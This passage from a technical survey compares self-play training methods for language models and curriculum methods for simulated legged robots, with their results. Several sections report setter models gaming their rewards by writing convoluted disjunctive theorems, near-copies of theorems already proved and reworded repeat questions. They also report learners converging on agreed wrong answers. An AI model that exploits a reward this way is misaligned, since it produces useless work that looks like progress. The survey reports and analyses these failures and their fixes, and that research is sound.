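In practice s is never 0, because the most common answer always has at least one vote. Some versions of R-Zero give no reward when s is below 0.3 or above 0.7, which would change the second row to 0.

R-Zero's reward is highest at one half, like learnability, p(1 − p). Absolute Zero's seems to favour problems that the learner solves once in eight attempts, but this is partly an effect of sampling. If the learner's true solve rate is 1/8, all eight attempts fail about a third of the time, and the setter then earns nothing. For a true solve rate p, the setter's expected reward is

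(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about 0.26. On average, then, the setter earns most from problems that the learner solves about a quarter of the time.

R-Zero's reward has a different weakness, which is that if half of the learner's answers happen to agree, the setter earns the maximum of 1/2 even for a question that makes no sense.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in maths, although it had practised only on programming tasks. Three rounds of R-Zero raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on tests of general reasoning by 3.8 points. The models and tests differed, so these figures don't show which system is better.

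They also don't show how much the setter's reward contributed. *CompassPlay* reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote its own programming tasks but received no reward for writing them. The model averaged 55.0% on coding tests and 48.0% on maths tests, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with Absolute Zero's setter reward. The reward seems to have helped a little with coding and not at all with maths, though the version without it was run only once.

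### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Pu and colleagues studied what keeps this kind of training from collapsing. They separated the rewards from the data gate, the filter that decides which of the setter's tasks enter the training pool. In their main experiment, a single model with 4 billion parameters both set and solved the tasks, which were to predict the output of a Python program.

When rewarded for true answers, the learner earned 1 for matching Python's output. When rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it answered each problem 16 times, and each answer earned the share of the 16 that matched it. The setter earned 1 minus the learner's solve rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the setter had claimed.

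The gate admitted a program to the pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response that the system could read as a task entered the pool.

Pu and colleagues ran the same combinations on a matching task in a small artificial language that was new to the model. The language has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The table shows accuracy after training. The Python figures come from a validation set and the others from 150 held-out expressions.

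| Setter's reward | Learner's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True answers | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own answers | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True answers | True answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own answers | True answers | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True answers | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
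| Own answers | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, every combination without the gate collapsed to under 0.01, far below where the model had started. With the gate, even a model that never received a true answer in its rewards reached 0.67. The runs without a gate also did worse than before on tests of predicting a program's input and writing code, while the runs with a gate improved on both.

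### Agreement on wrong answers

The agreement reward can teach the learner to repeat its mistakes. Suppose 10 of its 16 answers are the same wrong number, 4 are correct, and the other 2 differ from every other answer. Each copy of the wrong answer gets a reward of 10/16, or about 0.63, while each correct answer gets 0.25. The average reward is 0.46. Pu and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which raises the probability of answers that score above the average for that question and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The next update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

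Once all 16 answers agree, each earns 1 and none is above average, so the reward stops changing the learner, whether it is right or wrong. Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the learner's true accuracy from its agreement reward. Without the gate, the difference rose to almost 1 within about 200 training steps, so the learner's answers nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. With the gate on and the setter using its own answers, the difference stayed near zero.

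Agreement works even for a model that starts with an accuracy of 0.14. One likely reason is that a program with a fixed output has only one correct answer, so correct answers match each other while mistakes are more scattered. Programs with no fixed output lack this advantage.

### Programs with more than one answer

Using true answers in the learner's reward did not prevent collapse in Python either, because some programs have no single true answer. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time it runs. The output of other programs depends on how the computer displays decimals or on changes made outside the program. Without the gate, the pool filled with such programs, so the reward was a poor measure of whether the learner had reasoned well.

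The artificial language can't produce ambiguous programs. Without the gate, accuracy there stayed close to its starting level when the learner's reward used true answers, but fell to 0.38 or 0.18 when the reward used agreement. The twin task therefore supports Pu and colleagues' explanation for both kinds of collapse. False agreement can happen in either language, but the collapse with true answers requires programs with ambiguous outputs.

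The twin task gives weaker evidence that the gate improves learning. The runs with a gate finished only 7 to 10 percentage points above the starting level, and sampling error on 150 expressions is about 4 points.

The gate in Python is also fairly simple. If a program gives an unusual output in one run out of ten, two runs will match about 82% of the time, so the program will usually pass. The experiments suggest that the gate doesn't have to catch every ambiguous program, but they don't show how many it missed.

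### Why true answers for the setter sped up the collapse

When the learner was rewarded for agreement among its answers and there was no gate, training in Python collapsed in fewer steps if the setter's reward used true answers. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that true answers lead the setter to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the learner's answers converge more easily. The learner cannot tell whether they have converged on the right answer, so it reaches false agreement sooner.

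This explanation is hard to reconcile with the effect of the gate. The gate also removes unclear programs, yet with it on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67. In the artificial language, the setter with true answers ended at 0.38, higher than the 0.18 for the setter with its own answers. The paper gives one result for each combination, with no measure of variation between repeated runs, so the faster collapse may be specific to the Python task or partly due to chance. It still suggests that better information for the setter doesn't make up for a poor reward for the learner.

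### How much can leak through the gate

Pu and colleagues then let programs that failed the check enter the pool with probability ε, the leak rate. They tested seven values of ε from 0 to 1, using agreement for the learner and the setter's own answers for the setter.

Problems appeared in the training data long before they appeared in the tests:

- At ε = 0.05, the difference between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out Python programs barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668.
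- At ε = 0.20, held-out accuracy was still 0.651.
- At ε = 0.40, it had collapsed to 0.004.
- A combined score that included other kinds of test was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting level of 0.313. It fell below its starting level only at ε = 0.70.

At ε = 0.40, a team that watched only the combined score would have missed a total collapse on the task it was training the model to do. Comparing agreement with true accuracy on a sample of training tasks would have revealed the problem much earlier.

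The share of bad programs in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the share of the setter's programs that fail the check. If half fail, a leak rate of 0.40 fills 29% of the pool with failed programs, and if 90% fail, the same leak rate fills 78% of it. Bad tasks can damage the model that writes the next ones, so the loop can get worse over time. Pu and colleagues contrast this with training on fixed sets of problems, where earlier work found that a grader with up to 15% wrong labels did little harm.

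In case early mistakes were especially harmful, they also trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then added the leak by setting ε to 0.05. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate. This is surprising because the same leak rate had done almost no harm when present from the start. Either a late change is more disruptive or results vary a lot between runs, so the thresholds are best treated as rough values for this system.

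Even with the strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. With true answers for both roles, it learned quickly for the first 160 steps and more slowly until about step 440, where its progress ended. In the run with agreement and the setter's own answers, fewer than 1% of the setter's late outputs entered the pool. Letting in more bad programs didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks or improving the curriculum instead.

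### Theorems that are hard but useless

Formal mathematics allows much stricter checking. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* to study why self-play stops improving in long runs.

The researchers selected 3,323 target theorems from a large collection of maths problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. They removed theorems that earlier models could prove easily and those that a model judged unprovable because of translation errors. The aim was to prove as many of the targets as possible.

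Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that was already trained to write Lean proofs. One is the learner, one is the setter, and the third is a judge that scores the setter's theorems. Each round works as follows:

1. For each target that the learner has never proved, the setter reads the target and writes a simpler, related theorem.
2. The learner makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
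3. The learner trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The judge scores each new theorem.
5. The setter trains on a reward equal to the judge's score multiplied by a difficulty reward.

The difficulty reward is 1 − p, as in Absolute Zero. It is zero for theorems that the learner never proved and for the easiest 30% of the batch. The judge's score is

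relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

Suppose the learner proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, which gives the theorem a difficulty reward of 0.75. If the judge gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, its combined score is 6, and the setter receives 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 before scaling. The setter receives nothing for an equally difficult theorem with a complexity of 3, however relevant it is.

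The complexity rule addresses a problem that appeared in long runs without the judge. The setter began to write theorems whose conclusions were long strings of statements joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's. Such a conclusion is true if any one part is true, but the learner may struggle to find the part it can prove. This may be why the setter earned a good difficulty reward for these theorems even though they didn't teach the learner much.

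For one target about the sides of a triangle, the setter trained with the judge wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a useful case to prove first. The setter trained without the judge wrote a convoluted set of alternatives for the same target.

### What each part of the system added

Bailey and colleagues compared the full self-play method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, for which they used the best of three training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million generated proofs. Self-play proved almost 10% of these, but with twice as many generated proofs (8 million). It was already making progress on them early in the run. From curves fitted to both runs, the researchers estimated that the share of targets proved would level off 7% higher with self-play.

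Removing or changing parts of the method had different effects:

- When the setter saw no target and had no judge, it wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the learner did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When the setter saw the targets but had no judge, the learner did much better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The estimated final share of targets proved was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full method.
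- When the setter saw the targets but did not train, the learner soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote. The result was still better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than with a trained setter.
- When the learner used a different training method, called CISPO, its proofs became too predictable. It then proved each theorem either every time or never, which left the setter with almost no reward to learn from. Self-play did no better than CISPO without a setter.

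The targets therefore mattered more than the judge. The drift towards convoluted theorems was large, but the judge raised the estimated final result by only 1.6 percentage points, and the estimates vary by about 1.1 points. Stronger evidence that the judge helped is that the full method stayed ahead throughout training.

The judge's instructions also contain a good deal of human knowledge. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the setter's theorems, and adjusted the instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The judge doesn't train during self-play, so it can't adapt if the setter finds a new way to exploit the reward. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a judge that learns.

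The 7-billion-parameter learner eventually proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. It took 6.3 million generations, including attempts at the setter's theorems, or about 1,900 for each target, while the larger model had only four attempts at each. The small model had also trained on the targets, and its total included every target it had proved at any point. The result shows that self-play can help a small model solve a particular set of hard problems, but not that the small model would be better than the larger one at theorems it had never seen.

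### Questions that only look new

R-Zero's setter has no judge or target problems, and its questions become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds instead of the usual three. A 4-billion-parameter learner's average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. An 8-billion-parameter learner's score fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

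Meanwhile, the share of the setter's questions that a separate model classified as equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's repetition penalty did not prevent this because it compares only the wording of questions within the current batch. The setter can avoid the penalty by repeating a question from an earlier round, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation.

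Li and colleagues changed both parts of the penalty. A coding model first translates each question into a short program for solving it, replacing words like "chickens" or "cars" with neutral names. The system then compares this program with those for all earlier questions, and the setter loses reward if the program is too close to any one of them or to the collection as a whole. Old questions also make up 30% of the learner's training data.

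With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter learner kept improving and reached 52.6 in the fifth round. It reached 49.6 without the memory of earlier questions and 50.5 without the comparison of solution methods. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%.

The setter also kept the difficulty on target. In each round, the current learner solved between 47% and 51% of a sample of new questions. A setter can therefore control difficulty well and still produce a lot of repetition.

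### Blocking part of the vocabulary

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's setter narrows even earlier, between the first and second rounds. With 4-billion-parameter models, the learner's average agreement on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86, above the 0.7 upper limit for training questions. Most of the questions had become too easy, but standard measures of repeated wording hardly changed.

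The remedy is to block a random 15% or 25% of the setter's vocabulary, choosing new words and word fragments for each batch. The setter can still use the words and fragments it needs for formatting. Because the blocked items keep changing, the setter can't rely on one template or learn a permanent set of substitutes.

With 8-billion-parameter models, the learner's average score on six maths tests was 38.9 before training, 39.4 after five rounds of ordinary R-Zero, and 43.8 with 25% blocked. With 4-billion-parameter models, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. Smaller models seem less able to find other ways to write a sensible question.

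Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the loop by training new 4-billion-parameter learners only on questions whose answers an outside model had confirmed. Learners trained on questions from the setter with a restricted vocabulary scored 41.3 on average, compared with 38.2 for those trained on questions from the ordinary setter. The more varied questions were therefore better training data even after the researchers had removed those with unconfirmed answers.

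### Rewarding the direction of learning

A difficulty reward can't distinguish between two problems that the learner solves half the time, even if only one teaches it something useful. *CompassPlay* estimates the difference from the gradients of the learner's error. Let g be the gradient for a correct solution to the new problem and g_ref the gradient for solutions to a set of reference problems. A training step of size η on the new problem reduces the error on the reference problems by approximately

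η(g · g_ref).

The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between g and g_ref. It is 1 if practice on the new problem would change the parameters in exactly the direction that helps on the reference problems, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if practice would make the learner worse at the reference problems. The reward depends only on direction, so the setter doesn't earn more just because a problem causes large changes.

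With 32 maths problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on maths tests, averaged over three runs. The maths gain is less certain because the maths scores varied considerably between runs. Each training step took over a third longer.

In the theorem-proving version, the setter could exploit the reward by copying. It read a theorem that the learner had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that theorem's proof, so the easiest way to match the gradient was to write the same theorem again. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the one the setter had read. In a separate check, 77.5% differed from the original only in their names.

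*CompassPlay* solved this by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much of the wording the two theorems share. Near copies then fell below 0.5%. On the same 3,323 targets that Bailey and colleagues used, the learner proved 2,031 in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. The final difference is small, and the main benefit was earlier progress. A reward for novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward.

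### Bad rewards or unfiltered data

Pu and colleagues conclude that unfiltered data is the main cause of instability and that research has overemphasized rewards. Bailey and colleagues blame a setter reward that depends only on difficulty. The two groups studied different failures, so they disagree less than it seems. Pu's model lost nearly all of its ability within a few hundred steps, while Bailey's kept learning but left many targets unproved.

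The evidence suggests that filtering matters more than the reward in preventing sudden collapse. In Python, training with the same rewards succeeded with the gate and failed without it. In the artificial language, however, grading the learner against true answers was enough to prevent collapse without a gate, so the reward did matter once every task had a definite answer. All the experiments also rewarded the setter most for tasks that the learner never solved. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks, and Pu and colleagues did not test whether that would make training without a gate more stable.

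R-Zero trains on majority answers without any outside check and doesn't collapse to zero, possibly because its learner trains only on questions where agreement is moderate. This excludes questions where the learner already gives the same wrong answer every time. Its runs are also short. Li and colleagues trained their learner for 75 steps over five rounds, while false agreement took about 200 steps to become complete in Python. The two kinds of step aren't equivalent, but a longer run of R-Zero could collapse.

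Poor data is a problem in R-Zero. Dineen and colleagues found that between 56% and 81% of the setter's answers were correct in the first round, but only 32% to 39% were in the last. Blocking vocabulary made the answers slightly less accurate, but the learner improved anyway, so narrow questions and wrong answers seem to be separate problems.

The evidence suggests that the setter's reward causes the slow progress and repetition. Lean accepted only valid proofs, but the setter still drifted towards useless theorems. *CompassPlay*'s setter produced copies under the same strict checking. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained setters with a validity gate and a reward based on predicted difficulty. This raised the share of programming tasks at the right difficulty for a 7-billion-parameter learner from 5.3% to 12.6%, but the setter's tasks became concentrated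 on one topic. Using the lowest of several predictions as the reward reduced this concentration.

A stricter filter might also work against useless problems. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the judge affected only the setter's reward, and the learner could still train on a convoluted theorem if it found a proof. They did not try using the judge to keep such theorems out of the training data, so it isn't clear whether the judge helps more by shaping the reward or by filtering the data. Pu and colleagues suggest that the two approaches could be combined.

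The first thing to check is whether each problem has a definite answer that something outside the models can verify. Verification is difficult for long tasks in which an agent uses apps or moves around a virtual house. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the idea behind asymmetric self-play, having the setter explore the environment and carry out a task before describing it to the learner. The system saves the final state as the test of success, and saves intermediate states that can earn the learner partial credit. On a benchmark of everyday app tasks, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 51.9% for the best other self-play method and 62.7% for training on tasks written by people.

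## Testing how robust the trained policy is

Success on the setter's own tasks can't show how robust the learner is, so a fair test uses held-out levels. It has six steps:

1. Fix the level space by writing down which parameters can vary and by how much.
2. Build held-out levels, including some that a random generator would rarely produce.
3. Choose baselines, including some with no setter.
4. Give every method the same budget.
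5. Measure success on average and on each learner's worst levels.
6. Compare the learners level by level.

### The level space and the held-out levels

The best training method can depend on the level space. Rutherford and colleagues retested their learners on levels with at most half the usual maximum number of obstacles. In JaxNav, the robot-navigation simulator, their method, Sampling For Learnability, still performed best. In MiniGrid, all the methods, including domain randomisation, performed very similarly, so a team that tested only on these sparse mazes would see no benefit from a setter. They suggest that difficulty in MiniGrid comes mostly from the number of walls, whereas a JaxNav robot needs careful steering even around a few obstacles.

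The test levels also have to be solvable. If 5% of them are impossible, every learner scores zero on its worst 5%, so that score can't be used to compare learners. In a maze, a program can check for a path to the goal, but rough terrain has no such simple check. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares training methods on simulated four-legged robots. For one measure, it counts a level as solvable if any of the trained learners crossed it at least once. This excludes levels that only a better learner could cross, so the measure can understate how much learners could improve.

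Many papers test on about a dozen hand-drawn mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of mazes is arbitrary, and that such a test does not address the claim that a setter protects against the worst case. Suppose a learner always fails on 1% of levels. Twelve random levels would include at least one of these only about 11% of the time, while 10,000 would include about 100. Hand-drawn mazes aren't a random sample, so success on them can't be used to estimate the overall success rate. They are still worth including, because they can contain long corridors and other structures that people care about but random generators rarely build.

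### Baselines and budgets

The most important baseline is domain randomisation under the same limits as the setter. PAIRED's early lead over random mazes disappeared when Jiang and colleagues allowed both methods the same number of blocks. If the setter starts from easy levels, another baseline should train on random easy levels, with no scoring or selection. If a field already has a hand-designed curriculum that works, the comparison should include that too.

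Methods can also differ in how much tuning they receive. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues first tuned PPO for domain randomisation and then used the same PPO settings for every method. They used another 60 runs to tune their own method, Sampling For Learnability, compared with 90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL, so extra tuning doesn't explain why their method performed best.

A training budget can be measured in learner updates, simulated steps or computing time, and methods use these in different proportions. The table lists the resources used by one run in Gilewicz and colleagues' experiments with the Go1 robot.

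| Method | Simulated steps | Steps that trained the learner | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random levels | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 1,000 million | 786 million | 0.7 |
| PAIRED | 2,000 million | 1,000 million | 1.3 |

Each method got the same number of steps. This count included the steps that ACCEL and replay use to score levels but not the steps of PAIRED's reference agent, so PAIRED got twice as much simulation as the others.

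Rutherford and colleagues mostly matched computing time across methods. In JaxNav with one robot, they gave Sampling For Learnability fewer updates to make up for its extra simulation. With four robots, they matched the number of updates instead. A run of Sampling For Learnability took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL on the same type of GPU, so part of Sampling For Learnability's advantage in that test may come from the extra computing time. Equal computing time is usually the fairest basis for comparison when simulation is fast. If the learner practises on a physical machine, the number of steps matters more.

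### Success on the worst levels

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the learner's mean success on its worst share of levels. If the solve rates on N levels, from lowest to highest, are p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_N, and k is α% of N, then

CVaR at α% = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k.

Suppose a learner always solves six of ten levels, and its solve rates on the other four are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its average solve rate is 0.86, but its CVaR at 20% is only 0.4. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

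Rutherford and colleagues measure it as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Let the learner attempt each level ten times.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest solve rates.
4. Let the learner attempt the selected levels again, and average only the new results.
5. Repeat this for each training run and for several values of α.

Each learner faces the levels where it performs worst, so two learners may be tested on different levels. This suits the claim about worst-case performance, because a learner can't gain from doing well on levels that are hard for its rivals.

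In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods solved the vast majority of the full set of levels, with similar success rates. On the worst levels, Sampling For Learnability was clearly ahead over a wide range of α. It also led on the worst levels in MiniGrid and XLand-MiniGrid. An average over levels that nearly every method solves can therefore hide most of the difference between methods.

*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) used a weaker test, measuring robustness mainly by the mean reward on 500 levels drawn at random from the full range of parameters. In car racing, Ray's method earned 650, compared with 617 for a curriculum that widened the range at a steady rate, but the standard deviations were 134 and 166, so the results overlapped a great deal. Ray's method also hit more obstacles, 0.60 per episode compared with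 0.39, but its cars covered more of the track, which earned enough reward to make up for the collisions. Mean reward alone therefore isn't enough to judge which method is more robust, because that depends on how much a collision matters.

### Why the worst levels need a second test

The second set of attempts in step 4 corrects a selection error. Gilewicz and colleagues demonstrate it with 2,000 simulated levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four attempts. By luck alone, about 125 levels will have no successes and about 500 will have one. The apparent worst quarter therefore consists of the 125 levels with no successes and 375 of those with one. Its average is

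(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 ≈ 0.19,

although no level is harder than any other.

The error grows as the selected share shrinks. With ten attempts at each of these levels, the worst 1% would appear to have a success rate of about 0.09.

Scoring the selected levels on new attempts removes the error, because the bad luck that put a level in the selected group does not carry over to them. Gilewicz and colleagues test every level in two passes of four attempts each. They rank the levels by the first pass and score them by the second, then swap the passes and average the two results. In the same simulation, this gives 0.49, close to the true value of 0.5.

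The correction changes how W01-TEK's results should be read. On mild terrain, the robot's learners succeeded 84.5% of the time after training on uniform random levels. On the worst quarter of levels, their corrected success rate was 84.6%, so the levels that looked worst had mostly scored low by chance. These learners also failed 13% of the time on flat ground, which suggests that the terrain caused few of their failures. On Go1, the same training method gave a success rate of 34.9% overall and 27.4% on the worst quarter, so some levels really were harder for that robot.

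A second test leaves a smaller error in the other direction. If the first attempts rank the levels poorly, some easier levels will be selected in place of the true worst ones, so the corrected figure is on average slightly too high when levels differ in difficulty. Making more attempts in the first pass reduces this error.

### Comparing learners level by level

Two learners with the same average success rate may have different weaknesses. Suppose learner A solves mazes 90% of the time and open rooms 50% of the time, while learner B does the reverse. If half the test levels are mazes and half are open rooms, both average 70%.

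Rutherford and colleagues plot every test level on a grid, with one method's solve rate on each axis. Levels on the diagonal are equally hard for both methods. In JaxNav, both methods always solved many of the levels. Sampling For Learnability did better on more of the remaining levels, but the other method did better on some.

Chance can produce differences on individual levels too. Gilewicz and colleagues combine 40 attempts per level, eight from each of five training runs, and compare the average difference between two methods with what chance would produce. If both methods have a true solve rate of 50%, their results on a level will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. This calculation covers only luck in the test attempts, so a larger difference could still come from luck in training.

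### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark of fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. They ran each curriculum five times on each robot, for a total of 350 training runs. Each run lasted 300 million steps on W01-TEK and one billion on the others.

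A level is a patch of terrain with eight adjustable parameters, such as slope, stair height, gap width and roughness. The robot receives a command for speed and direction, and succeeds if it never falls and ends at least a set distance from where it started. To make a random level θ easier, the program moves it towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat).

At difficulty d = 0.25, for example, a block 6 cm high becomes 1.5 cm high. Most robots rarely managed full difficulty, so the main comparison uses 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25. The researchers also tested the learners at d = 0.5, at full difficulty, and on seven types of held-out terrain, including regular stairs, trenches and waves, each at four strengths.

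One of the fourteen methods is a hand-designed terrain curriculum, adapted from common practice in legged robotics. Each group of 32 simulated robots keeps one random terrain and starts on an easy or moderate version of it. If at least half the group succeeds, the difficulty d rises by 0.1. If the group covers less than half the commanded distance on average, d falls by 0.1. The curriculum adapts to the learner's progress without a regret estimate or a store of levels.

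Each cell in the table gives the success rate on random levels at d = 0.25, followed by the rate on held-out terrain. The last column counts how often the method was in the top group, meaning it had the best average or was not significantly worse than the best. There are 20 top groups, one for each combination of robot and set of test levels.

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Top groups |
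|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random levels | 85 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 10 | 0 |
| Random easy levels | 90 / 55 | 62 / 39 | 33 / 24 | 60 / 28 | 14 / 8 | 4 |
| Random mixed difficulty | 90 / 59 | 61 / 43 | 26 / 27 | 36 / 34 | 16 / 12 | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum | 88 / 59 | 62 / 46 | 34 / 28 | 60 / 43 | 17 / 12 | 13 |
| Robust replay | 87 / 55 | 46 / 38 | 24 / 24 | 34 / 37 | 14 / 10 | 0 |
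| Replay by learnability | 86 / 56 | 45 / 41 | 22 / 25 | 31 / 45 | 17 / 15 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 91 / 58 | 54 / 45 | 28 / 33 | 55 / 38 | 17 / 17 | 11 |
| ACCEL, larger edits | 91 / 59 | 49 / 42 | 25 / 26 | 51 / 42 | 17 / 14 | 5 |
| ACCEL, larger edits and learnability | 84 / 55 | 57 / 41 | 19 / 23 | 60 / 37 | 17 / 15 | 4 |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 90 / 55 | 64 / 40 | 28 / 23 | 59 / 30 | 15 / 9 | 7 |
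| PAIRED | 82 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 27 | 18 / 15 | 1 |
| PAIRED, one-way imitation | 81 / 50 | 30 / 37 | 10 / 8 | 24 / 27 | 17 / 15 | 0 |
| PAIRED, two-way imitation | 70 / 40 | 25 / 21 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 35 | 18 / 23 | 7 |
| PAIRED's regret, edited levels | 89 / 58 | 33 / 41 | 26 / 30 | 25 / 32 | 17 / 21 | 5 |

No method led everywhere, but the terrain curriculum was in a top group most often, followed by ACCEL. Training on uniform random levels never reached a top group, even in the tests at full difficulty, which used the same kind of level. PAIRED did badly despite having twice as much simulation. It reached a top group only on Spot, where all fourteen methods were within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the random levels.

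Counting how often a method reaches the top group can overrate an unreliable one. On W01-TEK, PAIRED with two-way imitation averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points between runs. It still made the top group, because so much variation makes it hard to show that it was worse. Random easy levels averaged 90.2% on the same test, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and missed the top group. Two-way imitation led every test on Spot, but its learners almost never succeeded on Go2.

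Higher average success did not come with lower success on the hardest levels. On every robot except Spot, the methods in the top group for the worst quarter of the random levels were also in the top group for the average. On Go1, learners trained with the terrain curriculum succeeded 62.3% of the time overall and 60.9% of the time on their worst quarter.

Gilewicz and colleagues also increased one terrain feature at a time, leaving the rest flat, to find the point where success fell to 50%. On Go1, the limit for climbing stairs was 4.1 cm per step with the terrain curriculum and 3.0 cm with uniform random levels. On Go2 and Spot, no method could reliably cross even the narrowest gap in the test. These limits are more useful to an engineer than an overall success rate because they show which terrain a robot should avoid.

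### How much of the gain is just easier levels

ACCEL and the terrain curriculum both give the learner easier levels than a uniform random generator does. The two simpler baselines, which don't use the learner's results, show how much of the robustness comes from easier levels. One trains on random levels at d = 0.1 throughout, and the other gives each random level a random difficulty.

On Go1's random levels, training on easy levels raised success from 34.9% to 61.6%. ACCEL takes new levels from the same easy generator, then edits and selects them, yet it reached only 53.7%. On Barkour, easy levels raised success from 20.9% to 59.5%, about the same as the terrain curriculum's 60.1%. On these tests, a setter's whole advantage over uniform random levels could have come from easier practice. On Spot, however, easy levels didn't help.

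The easy levels are also closer than the uniform ones to the d = 0.25 test levels, but this can't fully explain the result, because practising on easy levels also helped at full difficulty. On Go1, learners that had practised only on easy levels succeeded 13.2% of the time at full difficulty, compared with 3.9% for those that had practised at full difficulty, probably because a robot that falls almost immediately learns little about walking.

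This explanation does not fully account for the results on held-out terrain. On Go1, policies trained on random easy levels and policies trained with the terrain curriculum scored almost the same on random levels (61.6% and 62.3%), but 38.6% and 45.8% on held-out terrain. The held-out gap was larger on Barkour, where they scored 28.3% and 42.8%. Training on random easy levels did not reach the top group for held-out terrain on any robot.

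Varying the difficulty of random levels closes some of this gap without a setter. On Go1's held-out terrain, the best method scored 15.6 points more than training on uniform random levels. Easy random levels gained 8.4 points over the same baseline, and mixed difficulties gained 12.3. On Barkour, the best method gained 22.9 points, easy levels 6.0 and mixed difficulties 11.9. Mixing difficulties therefore gave between half and four-fifths of the best improvement on these two robots, and the remainder came from methods that respond to the learner.

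Results from robust replay also suggest that selection itself helps. Robust replay draws from the same uniform levels as domain randomisation and has no easy generator, yet it raised success on random levels from 34.9% to 45.9% on Go1 and from 20.9% to 33.5% on Barkour. It made no significant difference on the other three robots.

Testing only on random levels would have given a different winner on Go1, Go2 and Barkour. On Barkour, replay by learnability was far behind on random levels at 31.1% but led on held-out terrain at 45.2%.

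The robots' controllers sensed their own bodies but not the ground ahead. A controller that could see a gap might gain more from practising on hard terrain, which could change the ranking. Every learner trained with PPO. Learners on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might also change the ranking. Because the comparison matched steps rather than updates, learners using replay or ACCEL got less training than those using random levels. The benchmark's learnability method simplifies Sampling For Learnability by keeping a running store of levels instead of rebuilding the set at intervals. The 20 top groups depend on up to 260 significance tests, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, so chance probably decided some of the close cases.

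Turning also limits the scores. On Go1, even a policy that followed the commands perfectly would meet the distance requirement only about 70% of the time. Methods that reached 62% or 64% on random levels were already near that maximum, which may partly explain why they tied.

### Outside the level space and against a new setter

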